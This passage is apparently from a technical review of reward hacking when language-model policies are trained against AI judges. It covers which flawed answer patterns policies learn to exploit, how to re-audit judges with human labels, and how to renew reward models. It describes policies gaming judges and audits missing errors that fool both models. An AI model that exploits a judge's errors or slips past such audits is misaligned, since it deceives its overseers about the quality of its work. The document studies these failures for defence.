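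The main experiment had 36 runs of 300 steps, with 256 responses per step and the judge's verdict as the only reward. Twenty-four core runs covered every combination of four judges, easy or hard problems, and the three starting policies. Nine runs used three other judges to test whether the predictions transferred, and three used a policy with no planted patterns. Every ten steps, the policy answered 100 separate problems twice. The researchers counted a pattern as exploited once the share of these answers that were wrong, showed the pattern and were accepted by the judge had risen by at least five percentage points at two evaluations in a row.

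Policies exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 runs. The first pattern they exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest false-acceptance rate in only 6. In 5 of those runs, it had neither the highest false-acceptance rate nor the highest production rate. The table compares what each measure would have predicted. AUROC measures how well each one separated the exploited patterns from the rest.

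| Measured before training | Named the first exploited pattern, 12 main runs | Named it, 6 two-pattern runs | AUROC, 24 core runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 | 6 | 0.974 |
| False-acceptance rate | 6 | 2 | 0.937 |
| Production rate | 2 | 4 | 0.847 |
| Judge's accuracy on ordinary answers | Can't name a pattern | Can't name a pattern | 0.379 |

The six two-pattern runs answer an objection to the main design, which replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples with degenerate answers. In these runs, the researchers planted only two patterns, in 3% to 3.8% of the examples, and recorded their predictions before training. They chose pairs in which the policy produced one pattern more often and the judge accepted the other more often. In four runs, the more common pattern won even though the judge accepted it less often (61% against 90%, and 69% against 86%). In the other two, the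 rarer pattern won because the judge accepted it three times as often as the common one.

The 12 main runs began from only three starting policies, so they are not 12 independent successes. Counting each starting policy once, including those in the two-pattern runs, exposure gave the right prediction for all nine and the false-acceptance rate for two. The AUROC column shows that the false-acceptance rate separates dangerous patterns from harmless ones well, but it is worse at choosing among several patterns that the judge often accepts.

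### When exploitation starts

If a pattern takes hold after earning a roughly fixed number of rewards, doubling its exposure should halve the time it needs. Measuring exposure as expected rewarded responses per step, Lyu and colleagues fitted:

onset step = 281 / exposure^1.03

An exposure of 2 therefore implies onset at about step 138, and an exposure of 4 at about step 68. The number of rewards a pattern had earned before onset ranged from 234 to 804, so that number is known only to within a factor of three or four. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold in the main runs, though some might have in a longer run.

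The timing predictions were less precise than the rankings. For each later run, the researchers recorded a 90% window for the onset step, with the latest step about 3.5 times the earliest. Onset fell inside the window in all nine runs where the predicted pattern won. But in the two-pattern runs it came early, at 0.62 to 0.73 times the predicted step, because the winning pattern became more common than in the runs used for the fit and so earned rewards faster.

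The formula also comes from a single training recipe. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 coding runs in which the reward came from tests that the policy could cheat. Some policies that cheated more often at the start took longer to reach the point where half their responses cheated. Changing the order of the prompts, the learning rate or the number of responses per prompt could substantially change when a given starting policy reached that point. Sampling more responses per prompt or putting easy prompts first tended to make it happen sooner.

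Deng and colleagues fitted a simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict the median onset for a 4-billion-parameter model under eight new recipes. The simulator's average error was 11%, compared with 24% for an estimate from five real runs of each recipe. A developer who wants to predict when the first exploit will appear, for instance to schedule audits, will probably need a few small runs as well as the exposure figures.

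### Why exploitation came only on hard prompts

All the exploitation happened on hard problems, which the policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts before fine-tuning. On easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times, it did not learn to exploit even patterns with exposures as high as 9.4. In 12 pairs of runs that differed only in the problem set, exploitation occurred on the hard set in seven pairs and on the easy set in none.

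The judges were no stricter on easy problems, since they accepted 14.7% of the degenerate answers on each set. The likely cause is how the training algorithm turns verdicts into updates. It takes the eight responses to a prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each one's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If the judge accepts a share q of the group, each accepted response receives:

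advantage = √(7 × (1 − q) / (8 × q))

If a degenerate answer is the only one of the eight that the judge accepts, its advantage is 2.5. If the judge also accepts five correct answers, the advantage falls to 0.54. Early in the actual runs, an accepted exploit was worth about 2.6 times as much on a hard prompt as on an easy one.

Rejected responses receive a negative advantage, so a pattern spreads only if its acceptances outweigh its rejections. Its average advantage is proportional to:

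(false-acceptance rate − q) / √(q × (1 − q))

If the judge accepts a pattern 60% of the time, the pattern's value on hard prompts, where the judge accepts 20% of responses, is 0.40/0.40 = 1, and training makes it more common. On easy prompts, where the judge accepts 64%, the value is −0.04/0.48 = −0.08, and training makes the pattern slightly rarer. As in the simple model of training, a pattern spreads only if it scores above the policy's current average. The vague answers in the invented example would spread only on prompts where the judge accepts fewer than 30% of responses.

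Exposure does not include this comparison. When Lyu and colleagues multiplied the production rate by the average advantage, the AUROC rose from 0.974 to 0.993, mostly because the new score ranked the harmless patterns on easy problems lower. The mix of sources also differed between the hard and easy problems, so difficulty may not explain the whole gap.

Other evidence on difficulty is mixed. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models that had not been trained on the puzzle games they played generally cheated more as the researchers made the games harder. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found less cheating on a harder coding benchmark and suggests this was because cheating was harder there. The two results are compatible if difficulty raises the incentive to cheat but sometimes also raises the skill required, although the degenerate answers that Lyu and colleagues found required no skill.

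### Static tests and training outcomes

A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers did not help to predict exploitation in these runs. One judge was fine-tuned from another and had higher balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity), 0.979 against 0.933. Yet policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs on hard problems, and its parent in one. The fine-tuned judge accepted two of the patterns on 63% and 61% of problems, compared with 13% and 37% for its parent. Ordinary answers almost never contain these patterns, so an accuracy test does not detect the weakness.

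Static probes, which show a judge flawed answers and record which ones it accepts, can test for errors that the policy never makes. Lyu and colleagues point out that in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, the less accurate judge failed many static probes, but the policy trained against that judge did not exploit it.

A judge's accuracy can help predict how much a policy will fool it when the errors the policy exploits are ordinary mistakes. In Wang's mathematics experiments, the judges had no reference answer, and the wrong answers that fooled them were fluent solutions with a faulty set-up or an arithmetic slip. The better a judge separated right answers from wrong ones before training, the less it was fooled later (a rank correlation of −0.69 across 12 pairings of judge and policy). But results varied widely among three judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters, which had starting AUROCs of 0.89,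 0.84 and 0.83. Their false-acceptance rates rose 37%, 67% and 85% of the way from their starting values to 100%. Wang also chose a more elaborate predictor in advance, but it did no better than AUROC on three new judges, though three are too few to settle the matter.

### Later exploits and repaired judges

Exposure describes the starting policy, so it predicts the first exploit but not later ones. In four of the two-pattern runs, the pattern that took hold first was the one the judge accepted less often. In three of those runs, the other pattern took hold 10, 20 and 130 steps later and had replaced the first by step 300, although its exposure before training was only 0.89 to 1.46.

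This follows from the advantage formula. Once the winning pattern fills most of each group, q approaches the judge's acceptance rate for that pattern, and only a pattern that the judge accepts more often can still gain. The policy may therefore exploit the judge's worst error second, as long as it still produces responses that trigger that error. The rare flaw in the earlier example with three kinds of response also won late. In the fourth run, the policy had stopped producing the other pattern, so the winner stayed dominant.

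Repairing one error may also just move the policy to another. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with a rule that rejected one pattern. In the two runs where they blocked the pattern that had originally taken hold, a different one took hold only 10 and 20 steps later than the first had. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues similarly that correcting a single bias in a reward model, such as a preference for length, redirects training towards the others. A developer who repairs the top-ranked pattern therefore needs to recompute the ranking.

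### What carries over to open-ended writing

Lyu and colleagues had a list of 14 patterns, programs that could detect them, and a rule that checked each answer against the correct whole number. The rule agreed with a blind check by hand on 195 of 200 responses. A developer training a policy to write essays or medical advice has no such list or rule.

The planted patterns were also far more common than natural ones. At the natural rate of 19 in 174,760, a policy would need 2 to 7 million responses to collect 234 to 804 rewards, even if the judge accepted every degenerate answer. That is far more than these 300-step runs produced, though a large developer's runs may produce that many. It is unknown whether rewards spread so thinly would build up in the same way.

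The production rate also seems to matter on open-ended tasks. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* added a fixed bonus to a judge's score whenever a response showed a chosen feature, such as praise for itself. The bonus was the same size for every feature, but exploitation on instruction-following and health tasks began anywhere from step 68 to step 478. It tended to begin later when the feature seldom accompanied good answers early in training, so that ordinary improvement did little to spread it. In two of the eight settings the policy never exploited the bonus, which the paper attributes to how rarely the policy produced the feature.

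Among a judge's natural errors, there may be no single one that a policy comes to exploit most. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies on medical and science questions against a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. At each checkpoint, they counted the rubric criteria that the judge had newly credited but that three frontier models all rejected.

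| Judge used in training | Medical: wrongly credited share | Science: wrongly credited share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The judges' mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. The judges credited answers that met only part of a requirement, read claims into answers that never made them, or accepted a loose match on topic. The mix barely changed during training and was similar for both judges. So the policy trained against the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, seems to have produced more of the errors that judge already made, without settling on one trick. Here a judge's accuracy before training was a fair guide to the errors that appeared in training, since GPT-OSS-120B had agreed with the panel on 92% of criteria and GPT-4o-mini on 76% to 83%.

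Developers can measure total exposure across all flawed patterns without listing them, because it equals the share of the policy's responses that are bad and that the judge accepts. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) uses this total as a risk score, multiplying the share of wrong answers by the judge's false-acceptance rate on them. The score correctly ranked settings by how far the judge's verdicts diverged from the truth after training, but it doesn't identify which error the policy will favour.

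*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) tested a similar total task by task, on coding problems whose short test suites had natural gaps. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task and counted those that passed the original tests but failed a much larger set. This count predicted which tasks would later reward wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. But the share of wrong programs that earned rewards did not grow over 400 training steps, so high exposure doesn't guarantee that rewarded errors will spread. In the largest category, all 55 wrong programs were different, so perhaps there was no common pattern for training to reinforce.

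Automated searches can suggest patterns to look for. *BiasScope* (2026) uses language models to search for unknown biases in AI judges. *RewardExplainer* (2026) proposes explanations for a reward model's preferences and tests them by editing responses, and it found six candidate biases from 50 pairs. Both methods examine only the judge, but exposure also depends on how often the policy produces each pattern, which a developer still has to measure.

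Selecting responses that a judge accepts can reveal the judge's errors before a policy is trained against it. Zhou sampled 16 programs per problem from an untrained policy and kept one that the judge accepted, if there was one. With a single program per problem, the judge's acceptance rate exceeded the true pass rate by 20 points. With 16, the gap was 59 points, though the true pass rate rose only from 27% to 29%. For open-ended writing, people could read the selected responses and identify their flaws.

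This only finds flaws that the starting policy already produces often enough to appear in the sample. If Lyu and colleagues' 14 families occurred at their natural rate, a pool of 1,920 responses, the size of Zhou's, would have only about a one in five chance of containing any of them. The invented rules in Liu and colleagues' experiment may also have been too rare at the start to appear in a sample of this size.

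## What a human re-audit should measure and how many labels it needs

People have to read the policy's outputs during training to catch flaws that emerge along the way. A re-audit compares the judge with human labels again. It needs prompts the policy has not trained on, responses sampled from the current policy, and people who label those responses without seeing the judge's verdict.

A person who knows the judge accepted a response may give it the benefit of the doubt, which would make the judge look more reliable than it is. The audited examples should also be new to the judge's developers. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends tuning a judge only on data separate from the human-labelled sample. If developers adjust a judge's prompt to fit certain labels, the judge will match those labels better than it matches new ones.

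Agreement can rise while J collapses, as in the example with three kinds of response, so an audit should report sensitivity and specificity separately. It should also report the share of good responses and the total exposure, which is the share of all outputs that are bad but that the judge accepts. In the example, total exposure fell from 10% to 0.5% by t = 10, while training was helping, then rose to 4% by t = 30 and 50% by t = 62.

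### Cheaper substitutes

Having the judge rescore old labelled responses takes almost no effort, but the policy may no longer produce anything like them. As with an anchor set, the result doesn't show how well the judge handles the policy's new mistakes.

A developer can also save labels by having a second model check the judge's verdicts and asking people only about the disagreements. Suppose the second model agrees with 850 of 1,000 verdicts. People label the other 150 responses and find that the judge was wrong on 90. A developer who trusts the agreements would put the judge's error rate at 9%. If both models were wrong on 60 of the 850, the true rate is 15%, and nobody has read those 60 responses. Errors like the invented refusals that fooled both judges in Liu and colleagues' experiment would be among them. Labelling a random 100 of the 850 agreements would turn up about seven shared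 errors, and each would count as 8.5 errors in the estimate.

Replacing people with a stronger model has the same weakness. In *AMA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of memory in AI agents, people labelled 300 answers, and the judge, Qwen3-32B, matched their labels 92.67% of the time. The researchers also compared the judge with four other models on the same answers, and treated its 92.8% agreement with GPT-5.4 as further evidence that it was reliable. Only the human labels could have exposed a mistake that both models make. All 300 answers came from GPT-5.2, so neither check measured the judge's error rates on other models' answers.

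### How many labels a rate needs

For a random sample, the number of labels needed to estimate a rate p to within a given margin, with 95% confidence, is:

labels = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / margin²

For an agreement rate near 85% and a margin of 5 points, this gives 3.84 × 0.85 × 0.15 / 0.0025, or about 196. The table applies similar arithmetic to other questions an audit might cover.

| What the audit has to establish | Human labels needed |
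|---|---|
| Agreement near 85%, to within 5 points | 196 |
| Agreement near 85%, to within 3 points | 544 |
| Specificity near 70%, to within 5 points, if half the responses are bad | 646 |
| Specificity near 70%, to within 5 points, if a tenth are bad | about 3,230 |
| A fall in agreement from 85% to 80% between two audits, with an 80% chance of detecting it | about 900 in each audit |
| At least one example of a pattern in 0.5% of outputs, with 95% confidence | 598 |

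Estimating specificity takes many labels because only the bad responses provide evidence about it, and successful training makes them rarer. Comparing two audits also takes many labels because each has its own sampling error. With 196 labels in each, the difference between the two agreement rates has a margin of error of about 7 points, so a real fall of 5 points could easily go unnoticed. If both versions of the policy answer the same new prompts and people label both responses to each prompt, the comparison has less sampling error.

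The judge's own verdicts can reduce the number of human labels needed to estimate the share of good responses. If the judge also scores a very large number of unlabelled outputs, prediction-powered inference needs about 1 − ρ² times as many labels as an estimate from human labels alone, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. For the judge with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7, ρ² is 0.375 when half the responses are good, so 196 labels with the judge are as informative as 314 without it. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* advises against using a judge if ρ² is below 0.2, while *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) argues that even a modest correlation saves some human work. These positions are fairly close, since a ρ² of 0.2 saves at most a fifth of the labels, which may or may not justify using the judge.

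### Finding rare flaws

If a flawed pattern makes up 0.5% of outputs, a random sample of 200 will contain none of it with probability 0.995²⁰⁰, or 37%. An audit that finds no flaw in 200 responses can't rule out a pattern that occurs in up to 1.5% of outputs. A sample of 598 will probably include at least one example of the 0.5% pattern, but a reviewer may take a single example, such as an invented source, for an ordinary mistake.

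Training favours whatever the judge scores highly, so a developer can check the highest-scoring responses first. Suppose the current policy produces 10,000 responses, and 50 of them have a flaw that raises the judge's score. The 1,000 highest-scoring responses include 45 of the 50. People label 150 of these top responses and 50 of the other 9,000, and find the flaw in seven of the top ones. With the same 200 labels, the chance of missing the flaw completely is now about one in a thousand.

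The raw result, 7 flawed responses out of 200, would put the flaw at 3.5% of outputs, which is seven times too high. The remedy is to divide each labelled response by its probability of selection:

| Group | Responses | Labelled | Chance of selection | Each label counts as | Flawed responses found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 1,000 | 150 | 15% | 6.67 | 7 | 47 |
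| All others | 9,000 | 50 | 0.56% | 180 | 0 | 0 |

The estimate is 47 flawed responses in 10,000, or 0.47%, close to the true 0.50%. Reweighting keeps the estimate unbiased because a response with a 15% chance of selection counts 6.67 times when selected, so it counts once on average. Reweighting fails if any response has no chance of selection, as when people label only disagreements.

Oversampling also lets a single label change the estimate sharply. If one of the 50 ordinary responses had been flawed, it would have counted as 180, and the estimate would have jumped to 2.3%. The estimate of overall quality is less precise too, with a margin of error of about 12 points if about half of the ordinary responses are good, compared with 7 for 200 random labels. A developer who wants to know both how good the outputs are and what is wrong with them should probably label a random sample for the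 first question and an extra batch of high scorers for the second. Once nearly every response earns the top score, as happened in most of Liu and colleagues' runs against non-reasoning judges, the score can no longer be used to choose which responses to oversample.

Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, combine this reweighting with the judge's verdicts:

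estimate = average over all responses of [judge's verdict + (human label − judge's verdict) / chance of selection]

The second term is zero for responses that nobody labelled. They also work out the best labelling rate when everyone has the same chance of selection. For yes-or-no verdicts, it is:

rate = √[(cost of a verdict / cost of a label) × error rate / (θ × (1 − θ) − error rate)]

Here θ is the share of good responses. If a human label costs 1,000 times as much as a verdict, the judge is wrong 20% of the time and half the responses are good, people should label about 6% of the responses the judge scores. If the judge is wrong 25% of the time instead, its verdicts don't help this estimate, and people should label every response.

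### Splitting labels between good and bad responses

Lee and colleagues give a rule for dividing a fixed number of labels when the purpose is to measure a judge's error rates for the Rogan-Gladen correction:

bad responses labelled / good responses labelled = (1 / acceptance rate − 1) × √[(1 − specificity) / (1 − sensitivity)]

A developer first labels a small pilot set, such as ten good and ten bad responses, to get rough error rates. The formula then determines how to divide the remaining labels between good and bad responses. It assigns more to the bad ones when the judge accepts few responses or is worse at recognising bad responses than good ones.

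If a judge has sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7, and a tenth of the responses in a batch are good, it accepts 36% of the batch. The formula then gives a ratio of bad to good responses of 1.78 × 1.73 = 3.1, so 200 labels should cover about 49 good responses and 151 bad ones. The margin of error on the corrected estimate is about 11 points with this split and 13.5 with an even one. An even split would need roughly 300 labels to match it. When half the responses are good, the formula gives 93 good and 107 bad, and the gain over an even split is negligible. Lee and colleagues derive the formula for judges whose sensitivity and specificity are both close to 1, so it is only approximate here.

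The rule is harder to apply in a re-audit, because nobody knows which responses are good until people have labelled them. Filling the quota of bad responses from those the judge rejected would be a mistake, because the judge is right about every bad response it rejects and its measured specificity would be 100%.

A re-audit may need fewer labels without the correction. For this judge, with half the responses good, estimating the share of good responses to within 5 points takes about 640 labels when they are used to measure the judge's error rates, but 384 when they are used to count the good responses in a random sample. Lee and colleagues show that when sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 0.85 before the correction can improve on counting. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was on AlpacaEval, an easier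 benchmark. The correction saves labels mainly when a developer can reuse the error rates on many later batches, which is unsafe when policies are trained against the judge.

### Letting a program choose what people label

Adaptive auditing uses the labels collected so far to decide which responses people should label next. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called AAELI, which estimates the average human label. If the label records whether the judge and a person agreed, the average is the agreement rate.

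AAELI picks responses at random until it has 30 human labels. It then trains a small model to predict the human label from the verdicts of several cheap judges and to estimate how uncertain each prediction is. Responses with more uncertain predictions are more likely to be selected for labeling, but every response keeps some minimum chance. The method reweights the labels to account for those chances and updates an anytime-valid interval after each one, so a developer can stop labeling as soon as the interval is narrow enough.

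The researchers used AAELI to measure how often DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with human preferences on 10,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons, with three cheaper models as helpers. The true agreement rate was about 62%. AAELI needed about 870 human labels for an interval 10 points wide, and the best rival method needed about 1,100. But a developer who fixed the sample size in advance and labelled at random would need only about 362 for the same width. The extra labels let the developer check the interval at any time, so the method is attractive only to someone who needs to do that.

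AAELI's rule for selecting which responses to label also accounts for only part of the headline saving. In simulations where only the selection rule changed, it saved 10.4% of the labels compared with random selection. Selecting responses on which the cheap judges were uncertain did about as well as random selection, and selecting those on which they disagreed did markedly worse. When all methods selected at random, AAELI's way of combining the labels with the judges' verdicts saved 30% to 36%.

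Sfyraki and Wang (2026), in *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*, give a further reason to expect little from choosing carefully which items to label. They varied an earlier method's mix of uncertainty-based selection and a constant labelling rate, and the narrowest intervals tended to come from giving the constant rate nearly all the weight. Across four datasets, a rule that quickly settled on a constant rate matched the more elaborate one and was marginally better on two.

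This work shows that a constant sampling rate is best among rules that set the chance of selection before looking at the current response. Yitao Li describes it more broadly, as a proof that uncertainty-driven sampling is asymptotically no better than a fixed rate, but a rule that looks at the response can in principle do better. Gao, Hu and colleagues show that the gain depends on how much human uncertainty varies from one response to another, and Angelopoulos and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the judge's errors. Estimating that uncertainty well enough to use it is difficult in practice, so random selection seems a sensible default, with oversampling reserved for finding rare flaws.

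Other methods have larger reported savings in labels, but their results are less certain. *AURA* (Zhang, Hung and colleagues, 2026) uses a few human labels to predict which of a judge's pairwise verdicts are wrong, then reverses them. With about 101 labels on 2,949 coding comparisons, it raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 63.9% to 67.2%. Standard classifiers with 590 labels made the verdicts worse, so they were weak baselines. For Qwen2.5-7B, 279 labels raised accuracy from 53.7% to 77.7%, but the result varied by almost 10 points between runs. In a separate test with Gemini 2.5 Flash, picking the responses at random reduced the gain only from 3.3 points to 2.8. AURA improves verdicts, but it can't replace an audit because it doesn't give an unbiased estimate of the judge's reliability.

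*Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) selects a subset of responses on which the judge's agreement with model-generated labels matches its agreement on the full set, and people then label that subset. Compared with random selection, this reduced the average error by 18.7% and the number of annotations needed by 32.5% across 15 datasets. But because the selection depends on model-generated labels, it could be misleading about a flaw that fools both the judge and the model that wrote the labels. That risk is serious when a policy has trained against the judge.

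### When the people disagree

All of these calculations treat the human label as correct. Gao, Hu and colleagues list that assumption as a limitation, as do Lee and colleagues, and *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* calls human judgment a pragmatic choice of gold standard.

If each labeller is right 95% of the time and their mistakes are independent, two labellers will agree on 90.5% of responses. A perfect judge would agree with each of them 95% of the time, and a judge that is right 90% of the time would agree with each of them 86% of the time. Human agreement was similar in *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models respect research integrity. Three people labelled 997 responses, and each pair agreed on 90.5% to 93.2%. Agreement was lowest on requests that disguised their purpose, both among the people and between the people and the AI judges, so an audit is least precise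 on the cases where the judge most needs checking.

Developers often compare the judge's agreement with people to people's agreement with one another. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), the judge matched individual labellers 86.7% of the time, and the labellers matched each other 88.9% of the time. With only 90 responses, that two-point gap is well within sampling error. In *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), the judge's kappa with the human labels was 0.405 to 0.469, slightly higher than the labellers' kappa with each other, 0.395. But the labellers had only 30 items in common and, as in the legal study, agreed too little to set a good standard for the judge. Averaging human ratings can also make the judge look better. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) found that its judge agreed with people better than they agreed among themselves, and attributes this to comparing the judge with the average of three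 ratings, which is less noisy than any single rating.

Labelling mistakes distort the measured flaw rate most when flaws are rare. Suppose 5 of 1,000 accepted responses are flawed, and labellers wrongly mark 2% of good responses as bad. They will report about 20 false flaws along with the 5 real ones, so the measured rate will be 2.5% when the true rate is 0.5%. Having a second person check every response marked bad removes most of these errors with little extra labelling. The second person should also check a random sample of those marked good, or the audit will correct false flaws but not missed ones.

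Extra labellers help only if their mistakes differ. If three labellers each have an independent 5% error rate, their majority is wrong less than 1% of the time. But if all three lack the expertise to notice an invented source, they will agree that the response is good, and a judge that also approves it will pass the audit. Near-perfect agreement, like that among the nine raters in Tiwari's study, can't rule out a shared mistake. For responses that a policy has learned to make persuasive, a smaller set of labels from experts with time to check the sources is probably more useful than a larger set from people who can only judge how the answer reads.

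## Renewing the judge with fresh human labels

A re-audit estimates how often the judge is wrong on the policy's current outputs but leaves the judge unchanged. Even if 200 new labels show that specificity has fallen from 0.7 to 0.4, the next training step will still reward the same bad responses. Renewing the judge means using labels on current outputs to change it, either by retraining it or by rewriting its prompt.

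Renewing a judge and measuring it require separate labels, just as an audit requires examples the developers haven't tuned the judge on. A developer with 500 labels might retrain the judge on 300 and measure it on the other 200.

### The renewal loop

Developers usually renew a judge in a loop:

1. Sample responses from the current policy.
2. Have people label them, usually by choosing the better of two responses.
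3. Update the judge on the new labels.
4. Train the policy against the updated judge, then return to step 1.

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*) ran an early form of this loop at Anthropic, updating their models roughly once a week. Their judges were reward models, the largest with 52 billion parameters. Crowdworkers talked with the current policies and chose between two responses at each turn. The researchers added these choices to the old ones, trained new reward models on the combined data and then trained new policies. They had found that reward models became less reliable at high scores, probably because few labelled examples scored that high. Policies trained to earn high scores gave crowdworkers more such responses to compare.

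The policies from the loop did better than earlier ones, but they also had about 20% more data and better training settings, so the researchers ran a controlled comparison. They trained one reward model on about 44,000 choices between early models' responses. They trained another on the same number, split evenly between early models, best-of-n samples and policies from the loop. Crowdworkers preferred the policy trained against the second reward model. The two policies also trained on somewhat different prompts, which may explain part of the gap, but this is good evidence from real people that labels on newer outputs are more useful than the same number on old ones.

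The renewed judge was still less accurate on better responses. The final reward model, trained on all the data, agreed with crowdworkers on 74% of held-out choices between early models' responses, 70% of those between best-of-n samples and 67% of those between the looped policies' responses. Bai and colleagues think accuracy fell because better responses are harder to tell apart.

Fresh labels also can't teach the judge anything the labelling question leaves out. To collect data on harmful behaviour, the researchers asked crowdworkers to provoke the model and pick the more harmful response. The labels showed what to avoid but not what a good answer to a harmful request looks like. Some early policies recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. More labels of the same kind probably wouldn't have helped, and the researchers planned to ask for the best response instead.

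### Which labels to keep and where to restart

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, compared ways of running the loop over four rounds. The models were small, with 410 million parameters in the policy and 70 or 160 million in the reward models. In place of human labellers, a reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions in each round.

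In the first round, the policy's true score fell below zero once training had moved it more than about 200 nats from its starting point. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive at that distance, no matter how the researchers combined the labels. It did so even with a reward model trained only on the latest round's labels, although that model had no more labels than the first one, so fresh labels helped without an increase in their number.

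Keeping all the labels from every round worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. The extra gain probably comes from having more labels, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton had found to reduce over-optimization. Averaging the scores of the reward models from different rounds was no better than using the latest model, though with larger reward models it came close to keeping all the labels.

The gains shrank after three rounds, and every design still showed some over-optimization after four. The renewed judge was reliable over a wider range of outputs, but a policy trained for long enough still moved beyond that range.

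The researchers also tested where each round of policy training should begin, and restarting from the original policy was the safest choice. When they instead continued from the previous round's policy, it over-optimized again in the second round, and its average true score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth.

Continuing to train the same policy is risky because long training leaves little variety in its responses. In the earlier example with three kinds of response, 97.8% of the policy's outputs were flawed at t = 100. Suppose new labels then fix the judge so that it rejects every flawed response. If the policy samples eight responses per prompt, all eight will be flawed on about 84% of prompts, and it will learn nothing from those prompts because the responses tie. The original policy gives a flawed response only once in 1,000 attempts, so if training restarts from there, the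 fixed judge can stop the flaw from spreading. The labels on the bad policy's responses are still useful because they teach the judge what to reject.

Restarting takes more compute because the developer repeats the policy training each round, and it discards anything useful the last policy learned. Starting partway between the two policies gave steady improvement but didn't fix the runs that had over-optimized badly. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) also kept all past labels and restarted each round. Its three-round loop beat methods that collected labels once, although the labels again came from a model.

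### Labelling more often and choosing what to label

A developer can also renew the judge more often, or choose more carefully which responses people label. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) tested both at Google DeepMind, using a policy with 9 billion parameters. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, rather than people, supplied the labels by choosing between two responses to each of up to 200,000 prompts.

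| Method | When the reward model gets labels from a newer policy | Where policy training starts | Which two responses get a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Never | Original policy | Random pair |
| Periodic | Every 400 batches (25,600 labels) | Original policy, each round | Random pair |
| Online | Every batch (64 labels) | Latest policy | Random pair out of 16 |
| Online with exploration | Every batch (64 labels) | Latest policy | The pair out of 16 with the least certain outcome |

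The exploration method finds the least certain pair by attaching 100 small networks to the reward model. Each network predicts which response the labeller will choose, and the method picks the pair on which the predictions vary most. For a prompt asking whether a comment was positive or negative, the most certain pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and a choice between them would give the reward model almost no new information. The least certain pair was "positive" and "Neutral".

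With exploration, fewer than 20,000 labels matched the offline result from 200,000. This tenfold reduction in labels applies to the full method, not to frequent labelling alone. It also can't be compared with periodic labelling, which only starts labelling a newer policy's responses after its first 25,600 labels and so is still the same as the offline method at 20,000. By 20,000 labels, the online methods had updated the reward model about 300 times.

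The win-rate curves show a gain from frequency. According to The Weekly Salt's *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, a newsletter review of the paper, periodic and plain online labelling both improved on the offline method, but neither matched exploration. So the saving comes partly from frequency and partly from exploration. Asghari and colleagues give no label count for frequency alone.

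Comparing offline with periodic labelling better isolates the effect of labelling frequency, because both use the same training procedure. The online method also trains on the highest- and lowest-scoring of its 16 responses and adds a small positive constant to every reward signal. Without that constant, performance collapsed after some number of batches. Comparing the two online methods isolates the effect of exploration fairly well, since they differ mainly in which pair gets a label.

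Neither online method restarts from the original policy, which seems to conflict with Wolf and colleagues. One likely reason they still worked is that the reward model gets new labels after every 64 prompts, so the policy has little time to exploit an error before the labels correct it. The paper's larger claim, a thousandfold saving at a million labels, relies on extending fitted curves well beyond the 200,000 labels in the experiment.

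### Renewing a judge with written feedback

The judges discussed so far in this section were reward models. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, renewed AI judges that write an assessment before giving a score. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan alignment research experiments. Each judge was another copy of the model being trained. Claude Opus 4.1 or 4.5 acted as the expert, writing a critique of each response and scoring it from 0 to 100.

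Training directly on the expert's scores raised those scores by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans, but it took on the order of 100,000 expert assessments. The table shows how much of that gain each method recovered and how many times fewer assessments it needed.

| How they updated the judge | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| No update, stopping when the expert's scores fell | 8% | 39% |
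| Rewriting its rubric | Up to 35%, 50 times fewer | Up to 35%, 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on fewer critiques | About 80%, up to 20 times fewer | 100%, 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on more critiques | 100%, 3 times fewer | 100% |

Rewriting the rubric helped with stories, but almost all of the gain came from the first rewrite. For research plans, rewriting did no better than leaving the judge unchanged. The researchers used most of the expert assessments for measurement. They wrote each story rubric from ten assessed responses, but used 800 to choose among 20 candidate rubrics and another 100 for each check on whether the policy had over-optimized.

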